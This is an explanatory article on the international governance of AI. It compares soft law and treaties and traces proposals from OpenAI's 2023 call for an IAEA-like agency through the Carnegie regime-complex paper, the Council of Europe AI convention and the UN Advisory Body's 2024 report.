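# Soft Law or Treaties: The Debate over a Global Regime Complex for AI

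## Soft law, treaties and the search for a single AI agency in 2023

International AI governance is the set of rules, standards and institutions that states use to try to manage artificial intelligence across borders. In 2023 several prominent people, including the founders of OpenAI and the UN Secretary-General, called for a single world agency for AI. Under most proposals since then, many overlapping bodies would govern AI instead. The proposals differ on how much those bodies should rely on voluntary standards and how much on treaties.

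### Treaties and soft law

A treaty, or convention, is a written agreement that legally binds the states that ratify it, once it has entered into force. A government first signs the text, which shows support and commits the government not to undermine the treaty, but the main duties do not apply yet. The state then ratifies the treaty by formally consenting to those duties, usually after a vote in its parliament. The treaty enters into force when enough states have ratified it to meet the threshold set in its text.

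Negotiating a treaty and bringing it into force can take a long time. The Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty with emission limits for industrialised countries, took three years to negotiate, and Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, count another eight before it entered into force. The United States, then the world's largest emitter, signed the protocol but never ratified it, so it was never bound by the limits.

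Soft law consists of international standards, codes and declarations that states and companies are expected, but not legally required, to follow. Governments can adopt such a text on the last day of a summit without waiting for ratification, but nobody has a legal claim against a state or company that ignores it.

How "hard" a rule is depends on more than whether it binds. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, distinguish three dimensions. Obligation means that the rule legally binds states, which must answer under international law for breaking it. Precision is how clearly the rule spells out the conduct it requires. Delegation is how much authority a third party, such as a court or an agency, has to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes and perhaps write further rules.

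Each of these can be high or low regardless of the others. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property is high on all three. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise, but it gives almost no authority to anyone other than its parties. Agenda 21, the action plan from the 1992 Rio summit, is detailed but not binding. The G7, the group of seven large industrial democracies, is low on all three.

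Rules can also harden over time. In 1985 states adopted the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which was binding but so general that it required little of them. Two years later they added the Montreal Protocol, which set precise rules on the chemicals that destroy ozone. Vienna was a framework convention, a treaty that sets principles and institutions and leaves the detailed duties to later agreements.

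Abbott and colleagues count vague or unenforceable treaties as "soft", whereas most lawyers, and most people who argue about AI, reserve "soft law" for texts without legal obligation. They also deliberately left compliance out of their definition, so that researchers could study whether harder rules change behaviour. A treaty can therefore score high on all three dimensions even if states ignore it.

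The number of states that take part is a separate matter again, and four existing instruments show how loosely it tracks legal force.

| Instrument | Legal force | Membership |
|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI (2021) | Non-binding | Universal in design; 193 member states adopted it |
| G7 Hiroshima code of conduct for AI developers (2023) | Non-binding | A club of seven countries and the European Union |
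| Council of Europe convention on AI (2024) | Binding on states that ratify it | Narrower: mainly European, though open to others |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Binding | Near-universal; India, Israel and Pakistan never joined |

Whether an AI instrument is soft law or a treaty does not determine how many countries adopt it. UNESCO's voluntary recommendation reaches nearly every country. But *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, records that the United States, home to many of the leading AI companies, had not adopted it despite rejoining UNESCO in July 2023.

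### Regime complexes

Political scientists use "regime" for the principles, rules and procedures that states accept in an area of world politics. Raustiala and Victor's 2004 paper *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* introduced the term "regime complex" and defined it as "an array of partially overlapping and nonhierarchical institutions governing a particular issue-area".

They studied the ownership of seeds and plant genes. The rules came from five sources: a 1961 convention on plant breeders' rights, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, a network of crop research centres, the World Trade Organization and the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity. A decision in one forum did not override one in another, and governments had never agreed which rule should apply when two conflicted.

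Raustiala and Victor expected this to invite forum shopping, in which a state chooses whichever institution has the rules that suit it best. They also expected negotiators to write broad, ambiguous rules and put off resolving the conflicts until governments had to implement them.

Climate change is the better-known example. In *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, a draft of their 2011 article, Keohane and Victor (2010) describe a loosely linked set of institutions with no overall architecture. These include the UN's framework convention on climate change, which has nearly universal membership, and smaller clubs such as a six-country Asia-Pacific partnership on low-carbon technology and the G20, whose members agreed in 2009 to reduce fossil fuel subsidies. The World Bank runs climate funds, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses the science. The Montreal Protocol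 is also part of the complex, since by some estimates it has done more to cut warming gases than the Kyoto Protocol.

Keohane (2010) lectured on the subject at the London School of Economics that November, using a slide that put the UN climate treaties in the same box as the Copenhagen Accord, a political agreement with no legal force.

Keohane and Victor expect a single comprehensive regime only where nearly all the most powerful actors want similar things across a broad issue, which was not the case for climate. They thought that pushing for one integrated regime might even divert attention from more practical work. They saw an advantage in the looser arrangement of a regime complex, because its separate parts can adapt while the science and the politics are uncertain, but they said it still has to be coherent, effective and accountable.

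A regime complex can include both treaties and soft law, so governments do not have to choose one form for everything. People who accept a regime complex for AI disagree about which form should come first and for which purposes voluntary rules are enough.

### The call for an "IAEA for superintelligence"

The public argument began on 22 May with OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), in which Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence. They used the term for AI systems far more capable than even human-level general AI. The agency would cover any project above a set threshold of capability or of resources such as computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict how widely developers deployed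 their systems.

The proposal was narrower than its headline version suggests. Models below the threshold would not need licences or audits. The agency would concentrate on existential risk and leave other questions, including what an AI may say, to individual countries. Although this was the best-known plan for a strong central agency, it began with soft law, since companies could first adopt parts of the regime voluntarily. Individual countries could then impose it, and the international authority would come later.

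UN Secretary-General António Guterres took up the idea three weeks later. At a press briefing on 12 June, transcribed in the United Nations' *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*, he said he would be "favourable" to an agency inspired by the IAEA. He liked that the IAEA was a solid, knowledge-based institution with some limited regulatory functions. He added that only member states could create such a body.

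In the same briefing he proposed a division of labour between international law and soft law, which got much less attention. He wanted international law where states can agree on red lines, and gave the example of a ban on weapons that kill without human agency. He wanted a constant process of producing codes and other "soft law mechanisms" where the technology moves so fast that today's norms will probably be outdated tomorrow.

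On 18 July, Guterres (2023), in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, welcomed calls for a new UN entity and named the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the IPCC as possible inspirations for it. These bodies do quite different work. The first carries out inspections, the second sets technical standards for aviation, and the third assesses research but does not regulate.

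### Why the nuclear agency, and where the comparison fails

The IAEA had obvious attractions as a model for an AI agency. OpenAI had cited nuclear energy as the usual example of a technology whose risks the world must address in advance. The IAEA also does two jobs that people wanted done for AI. It promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology and watches for possible violations of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to *UN chief backs idea of global AI watchdog*, a wire story in the Port Stephens Examiner. It had 176 member states in June 2023.

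The history of the International Atomic Energy Agency complicates the analogy. The agency was established in 1957 under its own statute, which is itself a treaty, eleven years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty whose rules it now checks. States greatly extended the binding duty to accept its inspections only after the agency existed.

Guterres himself listed three reasons why AI would be harder to govern. Powerful models were already widely available to the public. AI tools, unlike nuclear material, can move around the world with very little trace. And private companies lead the field to a degree seen in few other strategic technologies.

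The second of these is central to inspection, because nuclear inspectors count and measure a physical substance. OpenAI proposed tracking computing power and energy use instead. This is reasonable for the training of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because training on that scale needs a lot of specialised hardware. It does little about a finished model that someone has already copied or released.

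The other difficulty was scope. OpenAI wanted an agency to deal with the dangers of superintelligence. The UN was also concerned about discrimination, disinformation, weapons and poor countries' access to the technology, and an inspectorate for superintelligence would not have addressed most of these. A Carnegie Endowment paper concluded in March 2024 that the search for a single institutional solution had faded in less than a year because the challenges were too multifaceted, the actors too varied and the geopolitics too complicated for any one body.

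### One central body or many

Cihon, Maas and Kemp had examined the general question three years before OpenAI's post. In a recent case, Canada and France had proposed an International Panel on AI in 2018, the United States had blocked it at the G7 in 2019, and negotiations had moved to the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. The three authors drew six considerations from the history of other international regimes.

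Two considerations favour a central body. The first is political power. The World Trade Organization is so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. Scattered regimes, by contrast, can work against each other. The Montreal Protocol encouraged replacing ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, and this took decades to correct. The second is the cost of taking part. Every extra forum means more travel, more reports and more experts to hire, which burdens poorer states and civil society groups most.

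Two other considerations count against a central agency. The first is that central institutions are slow to build and can be brittle afterwards. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a tariff cut of 26 per cent. In the trade round that opened in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a cut of 38 per cent. A central body also gives lobbyists a single target to capture, and if it fails, the whole system fails with it. The second consideration is the trade-off between strict rules and wide membership, since strict rules keep states out and including more states tends to dilute the rules. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement left out most legal obligations so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but it later withdrew anyway.

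Cihon and colleagues think that whether a single agency would handle forum shopping and policy coordination better depends on design. Rich countries moved intellectual property from one UN body to another and finally into the World Trade Organization, despite protests from developing states. But campaigners against landmines also changed forums when talks stalled, and they won a treaty banning the mines. Coordination can also develop from the bottom up, as it did when many separate trade agreements came together in the World Trade Organization, though that took decades.

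Kyoto and the trade rounds were slow because many governments had to agree on binding terms, so they are evidence about large treaties at least as much as about central agencies. A network of several treaties could be just as slow. Some treaties are faster, though, and the Montreal Protocol followed its framework convention by only two years. Cihon and colleagues offer a stronger reason to expect delay, taken from earlier research on technology and law. Negotiations drag when a few states have much larger stakes than the rest, or when private firms know far more than governments do, and both conditions hold for AI.

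They concluded that a well-designed central body covering a coherent set of issues could do good, but that locking in a bad one might be worse than fragmentation. For the time being, they recommended monitoring whether the existing bodies were contradicting each other, coordinating, or filling gaps on their own.

### The interim report of December 2023

UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed a High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence on 26 October 2023, with 39 members from government, industry, academia and civil society. The body published its interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2023), on 21 December, after only two months of work.

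The members had looked at eleven existing organizations, from the IAEA to the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. They decided that AI had too many uses and too many interested parties for an exact copy of any of them. Instead, they took lessons from the IPCC on building scientific consensus, the civil aviation body on standards, the IAEA on monitoring, and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, on pooling research resources. New and existing institutions could then form a network.

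Those who gave up on a single agency could still support binding rules. The UN AI Advisory Body wrote that self-regulation alone would not protect the public interest, and that member states would have to enforce binding norms consistently. The United Nations press release for the launch, *UN AI Advisory Body calls for grounding artificial intelligence in universal principles* (2023), lists developing binding accountability norms among the functions of AI governance, alongside assessing the state of the technology, harmonising standards and coordinating emergency responses.

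The report assumed there would be several institutions, but how tightly they should connect remained open, as the Carnegie Endowment paper pointed out. The members wanted a new organizational structure to coordinate and supervise the rest, and the headline of the UN's press release still referred to "a potential institution", in the singular.

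## March 2024: Carnegie's case for starting without treaties

In a Carnegie Endowment paper published on 21 March 2024, three months after the UN's interim report, Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick argued for loose ties among the many AI institutions. They expected a regime complex in which most of the early rules would be soft law.

### Four functions and the instruments for them

Klein and Patrick divide the work into four functions. For each one they examine the institutions that other people had proposed as models.

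| Function | Instruments they expect | Models they examine |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific understanding | Expert panels that report often, and a register of new AI capabilities | The IPCC; the Montreal Protocol's three assessment panels |
| Standards | A UN declaration of principles, standards for each sector, and stricter codes among like-minded states | The UN's aviation and maritime agencies; the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) |
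| Sharing benefits | Money, computing power and training for poorer countries, with some safety conditions | Global health funds; the Non-Proliferation Treaty's promise of peaceful nuclear technology |
| Collective security | Codes of conduct, confidence-building measures, voluntary export controls and early warning | Cold War arms control; the Nuclear Suppliers Group; the Financial Stability Board |

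Klein and Patrick expected the scientific work to come first because it is the least political. The IPCC publishes a full assessment only every six or seven years, and a report on AI written at that pace would be out of date when it appeared, so they suggested several smaller panels instead. They thought a permanent body might grow out of the report on AI science led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which governments had commissioned at the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Such a body would not need a treaty, since two UN agencies set up the IPCC without one.

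Klein and Patrick expected governments to set standards on two tracks. The UN General Assembly could adopt a declaration of principles, and existing agencies could write guidance for their own fields, as the World Health Organization had begun to do for health. Meanwhile, the rich democracies would agree on stricter rules in a small group such as the G7. They would treat the UN's standards as a minimum and hope that other countries later adopted the stricter ones. Klein and Patrick also suggested that the G7 could check how governments carry out its voluntary Hiroshima code.

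Those who share the benefits of AI must decide how many conditions to attach. Global health funds such as Gavi, which buys vaccines for poorer countries, leave recipient governments a lot of choice. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers nuclear technology only to states that accept safeguards. Klein and Patrick expect AI aid to fall between the two, and warn that strict Western conditions could lead countries to turn to China.

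They thought collective security would be the hardest function. Because the United States and other military powers were resisting binding limits on autonomous weapons, they saw more hope in agreeing on principles for using these weapons. They also recommended confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals less likely to misread each other. Cold War examples include the hotline between Moscow and Washington and invitations to observe military exercises.

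### Why treaties would come later

Klein and Patrick give three reasons for a decentralised design. First, governments need to make progress on several unrelated problems at once, and no one body is suited to all of them. Second, separate bodies can have different members. Nearly every state can help agree on principles while a small group handles export controls, and companies can take part where their knowledge is needed. Third, governments can begin without a treaty or even a formal organisation.

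That last reason matters most for the choice between soft law and treaties. Klein and Patrick thought treaties would be impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term. Negotiation and ratification are slow, particularly in the United States. China and the United States were racing to lead the field, and neither yet had the fear of mutual destruction that eventually pushed Washington and Moscow into nuclear arms control. Private companies did most of the development and had little commercial reason to slow down, so a treaty among states would have to specify those companies' obligations.

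They expected some norms to become binding eventually. Their precedent is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, a non-binding text that prepared the way for later conventions. It is a good example of soft law leading to binding law, but the process was discouragingly slow. The UN adopted the declaration in 1948, and the two main human rights covenants that followed entered into force only in 1976.

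The argument that rivalry prevents treaties also counts against soft law. A government that refuses to sign a treaty because it fears falling behind has much the same reason to ignore a voluntary code once the code becomes burdensome. Klein and Patrick come close to conceding this when they discuss UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which opposes mass surveillance by AI. China and Russia both accepted the recommendation, but nobody can enforce it.

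The Carnegie paper acknowledges other drawbacks. With no institution in charge, different bodies may duplicate each other's work, leave gaps or pursue incompatible aims, and it becomes harder to hold governments to account. To address this, the paper proposes that countries negotiate shared principles from the outset. Yet it also notes that the G7, the OECD, UNESCO and China's foreign ministry already use the same adjectives, such as "trustworthy" and "human-centered", while their policies diverge. More principles of that kind would probably not help much.

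Forum shopping is another drawback, and a dissatisfied state may even found a competing body. The Carnegie paper warns that groups such as the BRICS countries might copy the G7's approach and split the world into rival clubs. A China-led AI organization has since appeared. The paper cites cyberspace governance as an example of how far such a split can go. Including China in some forums, as Britain did at its 2023 summit, might limit the damage.

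### FATF and enforcement without a treaty

Klein and Patrick's strongest answer to the objection that states can ignore soft law is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). The G7 created it in 1989 to fight money laundering and later extended its work to the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. It has no founding treaty and cannot fine a country, but governments take its judgements seriously.

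FATF sets common standards for national laws and financial supervision, and experts from other countries assess how well a government meets them. If they find serious weaknesses and the government does not fix them in time, FATF can put the country on one of two public lists, which it updates three times a year. The "grey list" is for countries that are working with FATF on their weaknesses, and the "blacklist" is for those that are not. In February 2021, nineteen countries were on the grey list, and only Iran and North Korea were on the blacklist.

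FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against blacklisted countries, but relies more on decisions by banks and investors to put pressure on grey-listed ones. Kida and Paetzold (2021) suggest in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* that banks may drop customers in a listed country because the extra checks cost too much, and that investors may treat the list as a quick measure of risk and move their money.

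In a working paper for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Kida and Paetzold tried to measure how grey-listing affects capital inflows. They used quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 for 89 economies, nearly all of them emerging or developing. A listed country may be losing investment for other reasons, such as slow growth or a poor credit rating, so they used lasso, a machine-learning method that picks out the relevant control variables from a long list of candidates. They estimate that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6 per cent of GDP on average.

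This is a very large effect, and there are reasons to doubt its exact size. In a simpler analysis of the quarters around each listing, they found that inflows fell sharply and then recovered, and that domestic investors had begun moving money out before the announcement. The earlier studies they review disagree. Kudrle saw little systematic effect on bank flows in 38 tax havens. Collin, Cook and Soramaki found that the number of payments sent to listed countries fell by 7 to 10 per cent, and Morse found an effect of around 15 to 16 per cent on bank inflows.

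A newer estimate is well below Kida and Paetzold's. Verastegui Lira (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, compared flows before and after FATF published its decisions and found that inflows fell by 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Countries recovered only 40 to 70 per cent of the loss after leaving the list. Verastegui Lira links this incomplete recovery to lasting damage to the relationships through which banks handle each other's foreign payments.

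So FATF can impose a cost without a treaty, although the size of that cost is uncertain. These studies measure money entering and leaving a country. They do not establish that listed countries improved their laws as a result, or that criminals laundered less money there.

A treaty does not guarantee enforcement. The International Maritime Organization, which has 175 member states, was created by a 1948 convention that took ten years to enter into force. According to Klein and Patrick, it made audits of its members compulsory only in 2016, and it lacks a way to settle disputes and even minimal enforcement provisions. In practice, national governments enforce the rules and can detain substandard foreign ships in their own ports.

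The International Civil Aviation Organization is also treaty-based, but much stronger. It audits governments and publishes the safety results, its members can suspend a state's voting power, and all of them are supposed to close their airspace to an airline that breaks the rules. Since aviation and shipping both have binding treaties, the difference must come mainly from how much power states gave each agency and what other states do to an offender.

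### What FATF costs the countries it lists

FATF's success raises a question of fairness, because governments that had no part in writing its original standards can lose investment for failing to meet them. The rich countries of the G7 founded FATF, and its grey list of February 2021 included Barbados, Burkina Faso, Cambodia and Uganda, but no G7 member. Klein and Patrick warn that developing countries might likewise regard a Western rating system for AI as one more attempt by privileged powers to impose their rules. They advise working with democracies in the Global South, above all India, when drafting the standards.

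The pressure is also uneven. A bank can stop serving a small island economy at little cost to itself, but no large bank can stop doing business with the United States or China. The available estimates don't establish how a listing would affect a great power. Kida and Paetzold left China out of their sample, partly because of its size.

This matters more for AI than for money laundering. A FATF-style list might help smaller countries adopt sensible rules for using AI. But rules meant to restrain frontier AI have to influence the United States and China, where developers build most of the leading models, and those two countries could most easily ignore a bad rating.

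### Who would do the banks' job for AI?

Klein and Patrick propose that an AI body could rate jurisdictions to discourage companies from operating or investing in those with low standards. But while a bank that deals with a listed country takes on extra cost and legal risk, an AI developer might save money by moving somewhere with weak rules. Klein and Patrick themselves warn elsewhere in the paper that companies may move to places with lax regulation.

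Other firms might be better placed to apply the pressure. Chip makers and cloud companies could refuse to supply a developer in a badly governed jurisdiction, insurers could charge it more, and governments could decline to buy its products. But these firms would need a reason to turn down business. Banks have one because their own governments can punish them for handling criminal money. FATF's standards are soft law, but they work largely because countries enforce them through national laws.

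International banking rules depend on national law in a similar way. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets standards for how much capital banks should hold, which bind a bank only after its own government or regulator adopts them. The Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries set up in 2009 during the financial crisis, watches for threats to the whole financial system and promotes common standards. It has no treaty either, only a memorandum of understanding, and relies on its members to act within their own countries.

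For AI, much of that national law does not exist. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined the rules of nineteen countries and the European Union. They chose places that have no frontier developer but still have influence as markets or rule-makers. They looked for rules on assessing the risks of AI models, evaluating the models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents.

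Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law. No jurisdiction outside the EU had a binding rule that required developers to have their models evaluated. Many governments had set up bodies to test AI, but almost none of these bodies had the power to act on what they found.

A soft-law network for AI would therefore lack much of the legal backing that FATF enjoys. How much that matters depends partly on whether strict rules in one market affect the others. Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement on this point. Christoph argues that a company can sell the same model everywhere while giving European customers the full safety documents and everyone else the minimum. Iradukunda argues that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that building a different version for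 each market would cost too much. If Iradukunda is right, European law could raise standards well beyond Europe.

Treaties depend on national law to reach companies, so a lack of national laws does not by itself prove that a treaty should come first. A treaty could, however, require each government to pass such laws. Schwab and colleagues think governments could close many of the gaps in their own laws without waiting for international agreement on which AI capabilities to prohibit.

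### The Council of Europe convention as a test of speed

The first binding international treaty on AI has since provided a fairly direct test of Klein and Patrick's claim that treaties are too slow. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, was finishing it when they wrote. The treaty covers AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

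Preparatory work began in 2019, when a committee studied whether such a treaty was feasible, and a second committee took over in 2022, according to European Sources Online's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The Council adopted the text on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September, about five years after the feasibility work began. The G7, by comparison, published its Hiroshima code about five months after the summit where its leaders started the process.

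The hardest dispute was over whether the treaty should apply to private companies at all. In March 2024 Klein and Patrick reported large disagreements on this among the Council's members and observers such as the United States. As a compromise, the negotiators applied the treaty's obligations to public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. Each government must also address the risks from all other companies, but may either apply the treaty's obligations to them or take "other appropriate measures".

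Governments have used this freedom differently. Norway declared that it would apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private companies, Ukraine chose other measures, and the EU said it would rely on its own AI Act. According to Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights*, Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, argued that the opt-in made the treaty "not especially legally binding" and criticised its exception for national security.

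The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty register, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed 21 signatories but only one ratification, by the EU. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026, after the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101. Because the EU is not a Council member, at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from member states.

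The United States, the United Kingdom and Israel signed the treaty on the day it opened for signature, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. The Council of Europe's tally also lists 21 signatories and one ratification. It counts every G7 member as a signatory, although France, Germany and Italy are covered only by the EU's signature. None of these countries has itself ratified the treaty, which is still not in force more than two years after it opened for signature.

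This is good evidence for Klein and Patrick's claim that treaties are slow. China did not take part in the negotiations, so the usual explanation, great-power rivalry, does not apply. A group of mostly friendly governments still took five years and weakened the part on companies. It is weaker evidence against treaties in general. The convention covers a very broad subject, and some of the delay since 2024 is because governments have felt little urgency to ratify it. A narrower treaty on an urgent danger might move faster, as the Montreal Protocol did.

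The slow ratification also keeps other countries out. Schwab and colleagues note that the eleven states from outside the Council that helped negotiate the text included five from Latin America but none from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia. Cameroon and Ghana became observers on the drafting committee only in 2025, after the text was final. According to a Council of Europe note (2025), states that did not negotiate the treaty can join only after it enters into force, by invitation and with the unanimous consent of its parties.

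## September 2024: the UN Advisory Body's network and its conditions for stronger powers

The UN AI Advisory Body published its final report on 19 September 2024, under the same title as the interim one, *Governing AI for Humanity*. The body's terms of reference allowed it to recommend the functions, form and timeline of a new international agency for AI, but it decided not to, at least for the time being. Instead it proposed a network of light UN bodies, with a small office to coordinate it.

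The 39 members came from 33 countries, and the UN chose them from over 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024). They served in a personal capacity, and none had to agree with every point in the text. Carme Artigas, a former Spanish secretary of state for AI, and James Manyika of Google chaired the group. Other members worked for OpenAI, Microsoft and Sony. In an article that Asia Times republished, Zena Assaad of the Australian National University warned that such members might bias the advice towards commercial interests.

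### The seven recommendations

| Recommendation | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Scientific panel | 30 to 50 experts would report every year on AI's capabilities and risks, and at short notice on new dangers |
| Policy dialogue | Governments, companies and civil society would meet twice a year to compare their rules and share information about serious incidents |
| Standards exchange | Standards bodies, companies and scientists would keep a register of definitions and technical standards, debate them and look for gaps |
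| Capacity development network | Linked centres around the world would offer training, computing power and data to officials, researchers and entrepreneurs |
| Global fund | Public and private donors would pay for shared computing, data sets and testing tools in countries that lack them |
| Data framework | Governments and UN agencies would agree on definitions, principles and model contracts for AI training data |
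| AI office | A small team in the UN Secretariat would support the other bodies and advise the Secretary-General |

None of the seven proposals would create a binding duty or an inspectorate. Governments could choose whether to report AI incidents to the dialogue. The scientific panel would mainly summarise other people's research, and the members did not propose giving it a right to enter laboratories or demand companies' test results. The standards exchange could debate and list standards, but no government would have to adopt them.

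The data framework comes closest to law-making, but the members wrote that its results need not be binding law and that it would not create new rights over data. In Abbott and colleagues' terms, both obligation and delegation would be low.

The members raised the possibility of harder rules in one footnote. They suggested that the policy dialogue could debate a ban on AI systems that nobody can contain or control, and a requirement that people can always trace a system's actions to someone legally responsible.

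### The count of 118 countries

The members argued that this work belonged at the UN because the existing groups left most countries out. To show this, they took seven initiatives from outside the UN and counted which of the 193 member states were party to each. The sample consisted of:

- the OECD and G20 principles of 2019
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe convention
- a 2022 declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that works on responsible AI
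- a 2023 statement by G7 ministers
- the statements from the AI summits at Bletchley Park in 2023 and Seoul in 2024

Seven countries were party to all of these, and 118 were party to none. Nearly all of the 118 are in three of the UN's regional groups.

| UN regional group | Countries party to none of the seven | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 48 of 54 | 89% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 44 of 54 | 81% |
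| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 of 33 | 76% |
| Eastern Europe | 1 of 23 | 4% |
| Western Europe and others, including the United States | 0 of 29 | 0% |

Only the seven members of the G7 were party to all the initiatives. No other country could have been, because one of the initiatives was a statement by G7 ministers, so the low number is less striking than it looks.

The figure of 118 is more informative, but it depends heavily on the sample. The members left out UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions on AI from 2024. The General Assembly adopted the first resolution unanimously, so including it would have reduced the figure to zero.

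The omitted texts are all soft law and have the widest membership. The Council of Europe group, the only one in the sample that was writing a treaty, included no African country. So the count is good evidence that the best-known AI initiatives had narrow memberships, but not evidence against soft law.

It also does not measure influence, because the members counted endorsements, and a government can endorse a text it had no part in writing. Endorsements were inconsistent too. Brazil, China and Ireland endorsed the Bletchley declaration but not the Seoul statement six months later, while Mexico and New Zealand endorsed only the Seoul statement.

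Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thinks the count misses some of the influence countries have. *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN's blueprint* (Kerry, 2024) lists nineteen countries from the Global South that had joined at least one of the non-UN efforts, including India, Kenya and Nigeria. Kerry adds that the G7 invites African Union leaders to its summits. But nineteen countries are a small share of the developing world, and African Union leaders attend G7 summits as guests, so they cannot block the text.

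Moving the talks to the UN would not give states equal influence either. According to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), all states are members, but their participation in the UN's AI work varies widely, partly because of procedural rules and partly because some have far more diplomatic capacity than others.

### A say in the rules or a share of the benefits

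Poorer countries might want a say in the rules for AI, a share of its benefits, or both. A government has a say if it can propose, change or block a rule, and a share of the benefits if its people receive money, training or computing power. A country can easily get one without the other.

The UN AI Advisory Body offered more to spread AI's benefits. The capacity network, the fund and the data framework are meant to help countries use AI and build their own. The policy dialogue could be open to all governments, although the body's members also considered a smaller, rotating group for some discussions. But the dialogue would not write rules, and could only encourage the G7, the OECD and the Council of Europe to make the rules they go on writing compatible.

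The benefits were also modest. The members cited estimates that AI capacity-building needed $350 million to $1 billion a year, including donated services, which was less than 1 per cent of private investment in AI in 2023. They knew of a company in the Global South that had spent $70 million on a three-month training run for a language model. At that price, $1 billion would pay for about fourteen runs. They expected the fund to support small and medium-sized models, for example to train farmers in their own language, and did not promise access to the most advanced computing.

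It is also unclear who would pay. The UN's existing Joint SDG Fund, which finances work on its development goals, raised about $57.7 million in 2023. Private donors had given it $83,155 since 2017.

Scott Timcke, a researcher at the Cape Town think tank Research ICT Africa, thought the proposals did too little about economic power. In *Deficits, Gaps, and Compromises in the UN's “Governing AI for Humanity”* (2024), he objected that the Advisory Body paid too little attention to where data centres are, which laws apply to them and who controls them. He also saw no concerted effort to direct investment towards the Global South.

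In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, McNeil (2026) raises a related problem with a later UN proposal for a global AI fund. If large technology companies donate the computing power and models, poorer countries gain access to AI but come to depend on the donors, who keep control.

The 2024 proposal has the same weakness, since the fund would accept donated services from companies. As protection, the members wanted an independent board with seats for governments and civil society, and they favoured open models and computing centres spread across regions. These measures might make recipients less dependent on a few suppliers, but would not give them a say in how the leading companies develop frontier AI.

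### The case that the UN was taking on too much

Some of the sharpest critics thought the plan gave the UN too large a role. They were responding to a draft leaked in July 2024, which already had the main proposals. Fiona Alexander, a former US Commerce Department official, called it a "power grab" in an article for CEPA, a transatlantic relations think tank. She argued that UN headquarters works behind closed doors, and that authoritarian governments would use it to shape the rules for AI, as they had tried to do with the internet a decade earlier. She reported that the United States, Europe, Japan and others had refused to let a draft UN digital agreement pass by default, partly because of its AI proposals.

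Kerry makes the more practical argument that small groups of like-minded countries can act faster than a body of 193 members, and had already produced a code of conduct for AI developers and national safety institutes. He accepts that AI requires international cooperation, but thinks the draft never identified what work on AI risks was missing. He wants the UN to concentrate on access and training, which would give the Global South some of the benefits but leave most of the rules to the countries that already write them.

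The UN AI Advisory Body conceded that selective groups make sense early on, while governments are still experimenting. Its members thought wide participation would matter more later, because AI crosses borders and companies can exploit the differences between national rules. They also doubted that letting other countries sign up to a finished text would make it legitimate quickly enough. They described global governance of every aspect of AI as impossible and undesirable.

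The charge of a power grab does not fit the final proposals very well, since the proposed bodies could not bind anyone and authoritarian governments could impose little through them. These governments could still influence the definitions and standards that later rules rely on. The US government continued to object on principle. In September 2025, White House official Michael Kratsios told a UN debate that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Axios, 2025).

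### Why the members did not recommend an agency

Others wanted the UN to do more. During the consultations, some organizations had asked for a new body with "muscle and teeth". Global Partners Digital, a group that works on human rights and technology policy, was disappointed with the final report. It argued in *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024) that the members had retreated from the interim report's emphasis on common norms and were only filling gaps in the existing patchwork. It shared Alexander's worry that a New York office might be closed to outsiders.

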